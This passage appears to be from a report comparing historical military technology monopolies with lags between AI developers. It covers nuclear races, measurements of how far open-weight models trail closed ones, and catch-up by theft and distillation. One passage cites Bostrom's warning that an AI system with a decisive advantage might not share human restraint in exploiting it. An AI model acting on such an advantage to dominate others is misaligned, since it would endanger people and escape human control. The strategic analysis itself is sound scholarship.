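It is also unclear whether ASML leads because rivals can't build EUV machines or, at least in part, because they chose not to. Nikon and Canon both worked on EUV but never brought a production machine to market. There are only a few possible customers, so a second supplier might spend billions and never earn the money back. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China since 2019, which slows Chinese chipmakers but also gives China a reason to pay for a copy that no company would consider worth making.

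## How long did military monopolies last, and what did they achieve?

Weapons are a better guide than commercial products to how long a lead lasts against a determined rival, because governments will copy weapons even at a loss. In the twentieth century's main technology races, the nearest rival was usually months or a few years behind. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it had not gained lasting control over anything by the time the Soviet Union built its own.

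### Six technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. The dates and gaps below are his:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months | UK, 1952 |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 36 months | UK, 1957 |
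| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | China, 1971 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | UK, 1979 |

(The third place for intercontinental missiles leaves out Britain, which had missiles in service in 1968 but had bought them from the United States.)

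The median gap between the first and second country was 20 months. In three of the races it was four months or less, which is too short for the second country to have seen the first succeed and then copied it, so it must already have been close to finishing. The third country finished between five and 42 years after the first, so most of the world was never in these races, and the length of a lead depended on one serious rival.

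Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had begun, but if it took decades, several projects would be going through the transition at the same time. He warns that the figures are very approximate because they depend on which capabilities count as equivalent. For example, he dates intercontinental missiles by deployment, which makes the Soviet Union the follower, although it was the first to fly one successfully, in 1957.

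Leads were once much longer. China kept the secret of making silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed it.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

Soviet physicists had not been far behind in theory. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of nuclear material. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had reached a similar conclusion in 1940. Both pairs built on a paper Peierls had already published. Good physicists could solve this part of the problem with little more than calculation, and rivals did so at nearly the same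 time.

The Americans badly underestimated the work needed to build an atomic bomb, according to a study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought building the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans provided for about 40 scientists and assistants, but the technical staff eventually numbered about 3,000. In the spring of 1944, the laboratory's scientists discovered that plutonium made in reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied before. Their planned bomb, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, would probably have fizzled, so they had to abandon it and develop implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium from all sides. Nobody had foreseen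 the problem, and they could measure it only after a reactor had produced some plutonium.

The Soviet government had early warning of the atomic bomb but did very little about it at first. In October 1941, as the German army advanced on Moscow, a spy gave the Soviets a British report that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, but in early 1945 it still had perhaps a thousand people, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the country's first priority.

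Roughly three years of the 49-month gap came from the Soviet Union's late start, and one year from slower work. The Manhattan Project, the American effort, took about three years from 1942. The Soviet crash programme began three years later and took four.

### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. Without stolen information, the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's history of the Soviet project. On that estimate, espionage saved the Soviet Union about two or three years, and without it the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven.

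Participants in the Soviet project disagreed about how much work the stolen information saved. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote privately that it let them bypass many laborious phases. Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, said much later that Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Both could be right. The scientists knew from a stolen diagram which design worked, so they could pursue plutonium first and develop uranium separation more slowly. But they still had to check the design, because they could not risk a failed test by trusting a spy. Most of the staff didn't know there was a spy, so Kurchatov had to suggest promising ideas at seminars and let his colleagues work them out.

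The Soviet Union also needed a nuclear industry, which a diagram couldn't supply. In August 1945 it didn't know where it would get its uranium. Khariton helped find a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

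The engineering was difficult too. Khariton had asked for 70 people to design the bomb and needed many times that number. MacKenzie and Spinardi report particular trouble casting large, uniform blocks of explosive and setting them all off at the same instant.

The Soviet bomb took about a third longer than the American one, although copying usually takes less time than inventing. In Mansfield's sample, a copy took about 70% as long as the original product. The bomb took longer partly because most of the work was in mines, reactors and factories, which a copier has to build at nearly full cost. The Soviet Union also had to build them just after losing 26 or 27 million people.

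### Why four years were not enough

The American nuclear monopoly did not make Stalin give way. He expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb and decided the best response was to show no fear. Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe, and in 1948, the third year of the monopoly, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin.

The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin knew this from Fuchs, so the Americans could not bluff. Each bomb was about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, enough to wreck a city but not a country the size of the Soviet Union. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself bring about a surrender. The United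 States began to mass-produce bombs only around 1950.

To use its atomic bombs, the United States would also have had to fly propeller-driven bombers a long way over hostile territory, where by the end of the 1940s they would have met jet fighters. Nobody knows how many would have got through. The Soviet army was in the middle of Germany and, even without atomic bombs, could have retaliated by invading Western Europe.

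The Americans could have managed with fewer bombs if they had aimed only at the Soviet nuclear project, since a few reactors and laboratories make a much smaller target than an economy. But they would have had to find those sites, and for much of the Soviet interior the best available photographs were ones the German air force had taken during the war.

The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in Germany the following year. A country that overestimates its lead sees no reason to hurry, and may not start using the lead until it has nearly gone.

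The American government never decided what it wanted the monopoly to achieve. Some officials hoped the bomb would be a "master card" in negotiations, but they had no clear strategy for using it that way.

### The case for using the monopoly

Several very clever people thought the United States should use its advantage before it disappeared. For a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell apparently favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought war was inevitable and it was better to attack at once, though he may have exaggerated his views to please anti-communist officials.

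The advocates of preventive war correctly predicted that the monopoly would be temporary and that a costly and dangerous arms race would follow it. They were wrong to think war was inevitable. If it had been, fighting it in 1947 would have killed far fewer people than fighting it in 1967. But the war never came, and von Neumann's policy would have killed millions of people to prevent it.

Russell's version was more defensible, because a successful threat would kill nobody. He meant it to support the Baruch Plan, which the United States had already proposed in 1946. Under the plan, America would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The great powers would have had no veto over punishing a country that cheated. Stalin refused, since the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. Holloway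 thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered or told him, because he saw the American monopoly as the danger, rather than the bomb itself.

A serious threat backed by nine bombs probably would not have changed his mind. But the small arsenal was partly a choice. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, during the monopoly and for some time afterwards. The hardline route he describes begins with an all-out effort to build more bombs, followed by a threat to destroy any rival's nuclear industry. The United States had just finished a world war and did not want to make that effort, so the number of bombs and the lack of political will are not really separate explanations.

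Bostrom suggests that people might also hold back from using such an advantage because they dislike huge gambles, have moral limits, and can't foresee what an unprecedented act would lead to. He warns that an AI system with the same advantage might not share these inhibitions. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what an AI system would do, although a shortage of bombs and bombers would have hindered such a system just as much.

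### Which Soviet hydrogen bomb counts?

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be many times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The United States first tested a full-scale one on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion on 12 August 1953, nine months later. The Soviets tested their first "true" hydrogen bomb, in which fusion supplied most of the power, on 22 November 1955.

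Bostrom's table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but his 36-month gap evidently runs to the 1955 test. The 1955 date is better for comparing the same capability, because that bomb, like the American one of 1952, used an atomic explosion to compress a separate supply of fusion fuel. This makes the American lead about a year shorter than the one in atomic bombs.

For military purposes, even three years overstates the American lead. The 1952 American device weighed tens of tons and depended on refrigerated liquid fuel, so no bomber could have carried it. The United States didn't test a practical hydrogen bomb until 1954. The Soviet design of 1953 was weaker but small enough for an aircraft. During those three years, the United States had shown that it understood something the Soviet Union did not, but for much of that time it had no weapon based on that knowledge.

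Soviet scientists seem to have worked out their hydrogen bomb independently. By then they had a nuclear industry, experienced designers and a government that paid for everything, so they no longer had to make up for a late start.

### Later nuclear states

Anyone who expects copying to become steadily easier should be surprised by how long later countries took. These dates come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and some of the starting years are approximate:

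| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | |

(They use the 1953 Soviet test. With the 1955 test, the Soviet figure in the last column would be six years.)

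Britain is the most informative case, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote down what they remembered and set out to duplicate the American plutonium bomb. Copying the bomb took longer than inventing it had. They knew what the parts were but often not how to make them. For example, nobody knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. Their blocks of explosive also shrank unevenly as they cooled, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design, because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

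MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, conclude that tacit knowledge explains much of this. Designers and machinists had learned things that were not written down, and each new country had to learn them for itself. Pakistan reportedly received a complete bomb design from China and still needed several years to master implosion.

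The durations are weaker evidence than the anecdotes. Almost every country was building its reactors or separation plants while designing its bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Of the other countries, only the Soviet Union worked with urgency close to that of the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems. They also note that every new nuclear country's first test seems to have worked, which would be surprising if essential knowledge were still missing. Evidently, gaps in knowledge delayed these countries, but they had learned what they needed by their first test.

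By contrast, America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and one left its test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen to try a new material instead of copying a design that worked, so its failures are more informative about the risk of a new design than about the difficulty of copying an old one.

Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. That seems to be the fairest reading of the record. Going from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb was also easier than building the first atomic bomb. Every country in the table known to have taken that step, except France, did so faster than the United States, which had spent years unsure whether a hydrogen bomb was possible.

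### Have modern weapons become harder to copy?

Many international relations scholars assume that military leads are short because rising powers can use the leader's research without paying for it. Some add that global trade, civilian components and better communications have made this easier.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons are harder to copy than they were a century ago because they have become much more complex. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 made older battleships obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite its spies and a much larger industrial base than imperial Germany's. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli explain that an extremely small flaw can make a modern aircraft fail or show up on enemy radar, so its makers need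 years of testing to find such flaws. Rivkin's model describes this problem, in which small errors in copying a complex design bring large penalties.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of every other country, as The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) recounts. The failure of nearly every country to build a good stealth fighter supports Gilli and Gilli's view that copying is hard. Farley's point still matters for a race, because one capable rival is enough to threaten the leader, as the Soviet Union was when it tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

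Two cases are also little evidence for a claim about a whole century. Battleships and stealth fighters differ in more than complexity, and Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers when it built ships to match the *Dreadnought*. The atomic bomb was enormously complex for its time, and the Soviet Union still copied it in four years. Gilli and Gilli are probably right that copying the best modern weapons takes longer, but this gives the leader only limited security, because a rival can sometimes end a lead by countering a weapon without learning to build it. They note that better radar has already eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft.

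Being able to make a weapon is also not enough. Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a country adopting a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Countries that can't afford an innovation may look for an ally that has it, and those that can afford it may still be unable to reorganise around it. To adopt aircraft carriers, a navy has to spend a lot on ships and make large changes to how it fights. Libya under Muammar Qadhafi had the money but not the organisation, and Dennis recalls that it bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could use.

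Horowitz also applies the theory to suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to change its habits. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object to measuring a group's flexibility by its age, and think size would be a better measure. That dispute hardly affects the nuclear case. The Soviet Union was poor and devastated in 1945, but its government could direct hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, to a single task. Its national income would therefore have been a bad guide to how soon it could catch up.

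### The time needed to exploit a lead

A military monopoly can easily end before its holder is able to exploit it. The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. General Harmon's committee reported 46 months in, and it still didn't expect the planned atomic attack to win a war. An extra year of secrecy would then have been worth less to the United States than an extra year's production of bombs.

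The leader's deadline, however, is the date when its rival can do it unacceptable damage, which isn't always when the monopoly ends. One successful test in 1949 did not give the Soviet Union a useful arsenal. American production was only then gathering speed, and the American lead in usable bombs kept growing for some time. The Soviet Union could not do unacceptable damage with nuclear weapons until years after 1949. But if losing Western Europe to the Soviet army was also unacceptable, the deadline had already passed when the American monopoly began.

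Exploiting a lead can also shorten it. The Soviet atomic bomb project was a modest laboratory effort while the American one was secret, but it became a national emergency within weeks of Hiroshima. A leader has to reveal a weapon to threaten anyone with it, and doing so gives rivals both proof that the weapon works and a reason to catch up. Codebreaking is one of the few exceptions, because it is useful only while it stays secret. Britain read German messages for years during the Second World War without telling its Soviet allies how.

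In 1946 the United States was held back partly because it had to wait months for enough material for a few more atomic bombs. A developer can copy a finished AI model almost at once, but it would still need chips to run the copies, and its rivals could respond while it was building and testing any weapons the AI had designed.

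## How far apart are AI developers today?

On most measures from 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models were between two and ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't publish the trained parameters. The leading closed developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are much closer to each other. Outsiders can compare the leader with its followers every few weeks because AI developers release most of their models.

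The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, but Amazon also publishes weights and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The lag of open-weight models is therefore not quite the same as China's, though people often treat it that way.

### Computing a lag

One way to measure a follower's lag is to find how much earlier a leader first scored as well on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers models from different years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

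By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. The capability gap changes only when someone releases a better model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that day with a score of 368, so the gap was 31 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

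Because leaders improve in jumps, the measured gap also depends on the starting date. Suppose the leader first scores 150 in August and then 154 in November, and a follower reaches 150 the following April. The follower is eight months behind if we count from August, when the leader reached 150, but five months behind if we count from November, when the leader improved on it. Raschka uses the first method, and the research group Epoch AI used the second in its estimate for 2026.

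If the follower scores 152 instead, no leading model ever had exactly that score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) therefore gives a range, from the release of the leading model that scored just above the follower to the release of the one that scored just below it.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best models since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap averaged 7 points on its Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

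The extra month is weak evidence that the followers were falling further behind. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the method had changed from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days, which included the time followers spent between releases. The lag also varies a lot. For a few weeks in 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model.

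yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied one version of another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, to 324 open-weight models and followed the 23 that were the best of their kind when they came out. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the smallest in the series, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 that June.

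An analysis of 17 benchmarks was less favourable to the followers. For each test, the analysts set score thresholds, typically every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It had been growing on both kinds of test since January 2025, whereas the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking.

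The trends' different starting points probably explain part of this disagreement. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap opens whenever a closed developer introduces a new kind of model, and closes as others work out how to make one. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released V3, which was not a reasoning model, that December, and R1, which was, 25 days later. A trend measured from V3 therefore starts when the gap was near a peak, while one measured from R1 starts when it was near a low point.

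Cloutier and colleagues avoid this problem by timing how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and between 4.8 and six months to match the first models that worked reliably as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks. They appear to be catching up faster, but the evidence is only a few pairs of models, which Cloutier and colleagues chose themselves.

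Extrapolating such trends is risky. Dborin's *Prediction* used Artificial Analysis scores to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier.

### Why one model can have several lags

A single model's measured lag can vary by a factor of three or more depending on the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although the same model had the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's series.

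| Model | Released | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.5 months (Capabilities Index) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | about 8 months (CAISI's tests) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Capabilities Index) |

(The 3.5 months for DeepSeek V3 follows from Epoch AI's scores of October 2025, on which it beat everything released before OpenAI's first reasoning models.)

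The Intelligence Index combines ten tests, using weights that people chose. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the index in July 2026. Kimi K3 was strong at such work and ranked first on one popular ranking of web-page design, but it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

For the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so that they fit all the known scores as well as possible. The expected score of a model on a test is

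score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the capability needed to score 50%, and s measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model gains little from doing well on a test that weaker models also pass. scaling01 considers this the better measure of general ability, and the Intelligence Index a better guide to everyday usefulness. For a lead that might become decisive, general ability seems more relevant, which favours the longer lags for 2026.

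The longer lags are imprecise, though. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's place on the Capabilities Index from early results. The 90% interval runs from about the level of GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older than Kimi K3, to that of GPT-5.5, which is less than three months older. The lag also depends on the standard for catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant amount. If it required a higher score, its average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

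### The gaps between closed developers

Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

When a test separates the leading models, which one wins can depend on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard software and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). With software adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Even with the standard software, the gap of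 about nine points is less than the top score had risen in an average month since March.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers a longer period, using ratings from LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. A few companies with many models could have produced this result, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

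Developers improved most where they were weakest. If one developer was ten points further behind than another in a category such as coding or creative writing, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more in that category. Raman and colleagues concluded that random errors in the ratings could not explain all of this pattern. Some differences between developers persisted, however. Relative to their overall strength, Cohere did unusually well in creative writing throughout the period, and Anthropic did poorly in the English category.

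These ratings cover 59 organisations and include open-weight models, so they don't isolate the closed developers. They may also exaggerate the convergence. Once two models answer ordinary questions well, voters have little reason to prefer either, so the ratings would converge even if the leader were pulling ahead on harder problems.

### What a lag in months leaves out

All these lags start on the day the leader released its model, but the leader had the model earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the public got the similarly capable Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index 175 days after Fable 5's release. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 280 days behind, or about nine months.

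Followers also delay releasing their models. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so Raschka's 64-day lag would be 52 days if counted to the start of sales. scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing, which might add a month to the true lag. But Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, so unreleased models may not distort the lag more now than they did in 2023.

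Developers can also tune a model to public tests by training it on tasks that closely resemble the questions. Epoch AI and Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspect that open-weight developers do this somewhat more than closed ones. Lambert adds that it would be "incredibly naive" to attribute the success of open-weight models to tuning alone, because the models are genuinely strong.

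The longer lags on private tests are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, all the reasoning tests were private, so the subject might explain some of the difference. Analysts who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly. Even so, public tests alone probably understate the lag.

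A single figure for a model's lag also doesn't show that it can be further behind at some tasks than at others. Kimi K3.1 Pro was within a point of first place on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. But it ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which infers success from more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI for real tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The earlier Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking than in general ability (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may have scored higher on the tests they had picked.

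### When the lag is short and the gap is wide

The same lag in time means a wider gap in capability when the leader speeds up, and scores from late 2026 show that the gap can reopen quickly. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap between open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the tests in the index could account for a point or two, but most of the increase must reflect newer closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2. Describing the lag as three months makes the difference sound much smaller than the gap in scores does.

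Counting releases gives a similar impression. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, according to Cloutier and colleagues, compared with an average interval of 120 days in the reasoning era. The 8.5 months that followers needed in the reasoning era covered about two releases, and the 4.8 to six months they needed in the era of agents covered about three or three and a half. Followers got faster, but the leaders' releases sped up more. Unless each release now brings much less progress, the lead measured in advances has not shrunk along with the lag in months.

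The Capabilities Index showed less sign of a widening gap, at least until May 2026. Both of Epoch AI's estimates work out to 2 points per month of lag.

Catch-up time, unlike a lag, has to be forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends on the Capabilities Index to forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview. Moonshot's trend gave 23 December 2026, and the trend of the best Chinese models gave 7 March 2027. By these forecasts, if American developers had stopped at Mythos Preview, the catch-up time in July would have been five to eight months, while the lag was about five. Even this estimate assumes that Chinese developers would have kept up their pace with nothing new to copy.

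The followers did better on the Progress Index than those forecasts predicted. By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which is about as strong as Mythos Preview. scaling01's longer forecasts are even less certain because they depend on which index is used. In those forecasts, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never do on the Capabilities Index.

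### Outside the computer

Nearly all these measures cover digital tasks that give developers quick feedback. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in the Intelligence Index. Two of them, SciCode and CritPt, contain scientific problems, but a model answers them without doing an experiment. Epoch AI's data from October 2025 include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, but give it no score on the Capabilities Index.

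There seems to be no comparable series of lags for laboratory science or robotics. A developer that is three months ahead in programming could be years ahead in running a laboratory, or could be behind. Figures for digital work are a poor guide to these fields, because slow tests tend to increase a lead measured in time while reducing the number of advances it covers.

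## How do the followers in AI catch up?

A follower in AI can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, steal its models or train on their outputs. But the follower still needs chips to turn what it has learned into a model of its own, so how much it gains depends heavily on its computing power.

### Published methods and new staff

Published ideas spread quickly. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that researchers posted nearly 45,000 AI papers on one open server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. Rivals can sometimes copy a system from much less than a full description. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

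But the leaders can use DeepSeek's published methods too. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a leader with ten times as much compute still has ten times as much. The follower also has to train a new model. If that takes three months, a follower that understood the leader's latest model perfectly on release day would still be three months behind. In practice it would be further behind, because it also has to test which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

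Followers can hire staff who bring tacit knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. But the leaders can also hire from the followers, and they can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. China's developers may not depend much on hiring from the leaders. Dotterrer cites an analysis of the roughly 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's R1 paper, which found that nearly all had studied at Chinese universities and almost half had studied only in China.

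### Stealing the model

A follower that steals the leader's model gets a perfect copy, so it closes the whole gap at once. The nearest public example is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, outsiders had compressed it and adapted versions of it to follow instructions and handle images.

The file doesn't contain the training data or its makers' experience, though, so a thief that can't improve the model falls behind again when the leader releases the next one. The thief also needs chips to run its copy. The economist Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that even an honest developer can run short of chips. Moonshot, for example, had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3. A government that wanted the model only for weapons research would need far fewer chips than a company with millions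 of customers, so theft is more useful to a government.

### How distillation works

A follower that can't get the model itself can still learn from its answers. It writes many prompts that cover the skill it wants, collects the leader's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discards the bad ones. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces

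−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the follower's model gives to the leader's next token.

In the original 2015 version of distillation, the student model also learned from the probabilities of the tokens that the teacher did not choose. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for that, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. A follower therefore learns less from each answer, but it can collect a great many answers.

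About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Epoch AI compares R1 with three students of different sizes on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
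| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability on easier problems but lost much more on harder ones. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks outside the tests their makers had in mind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower approach the leader's general ability with several times less compute, which narrows a tenfold compute disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

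### The complaints of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have got 150 to 400 billion tokens this way, enough to make a real difference to a model, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much.

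When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The leak delay for any skill that a released model displays can therefore be about a day.

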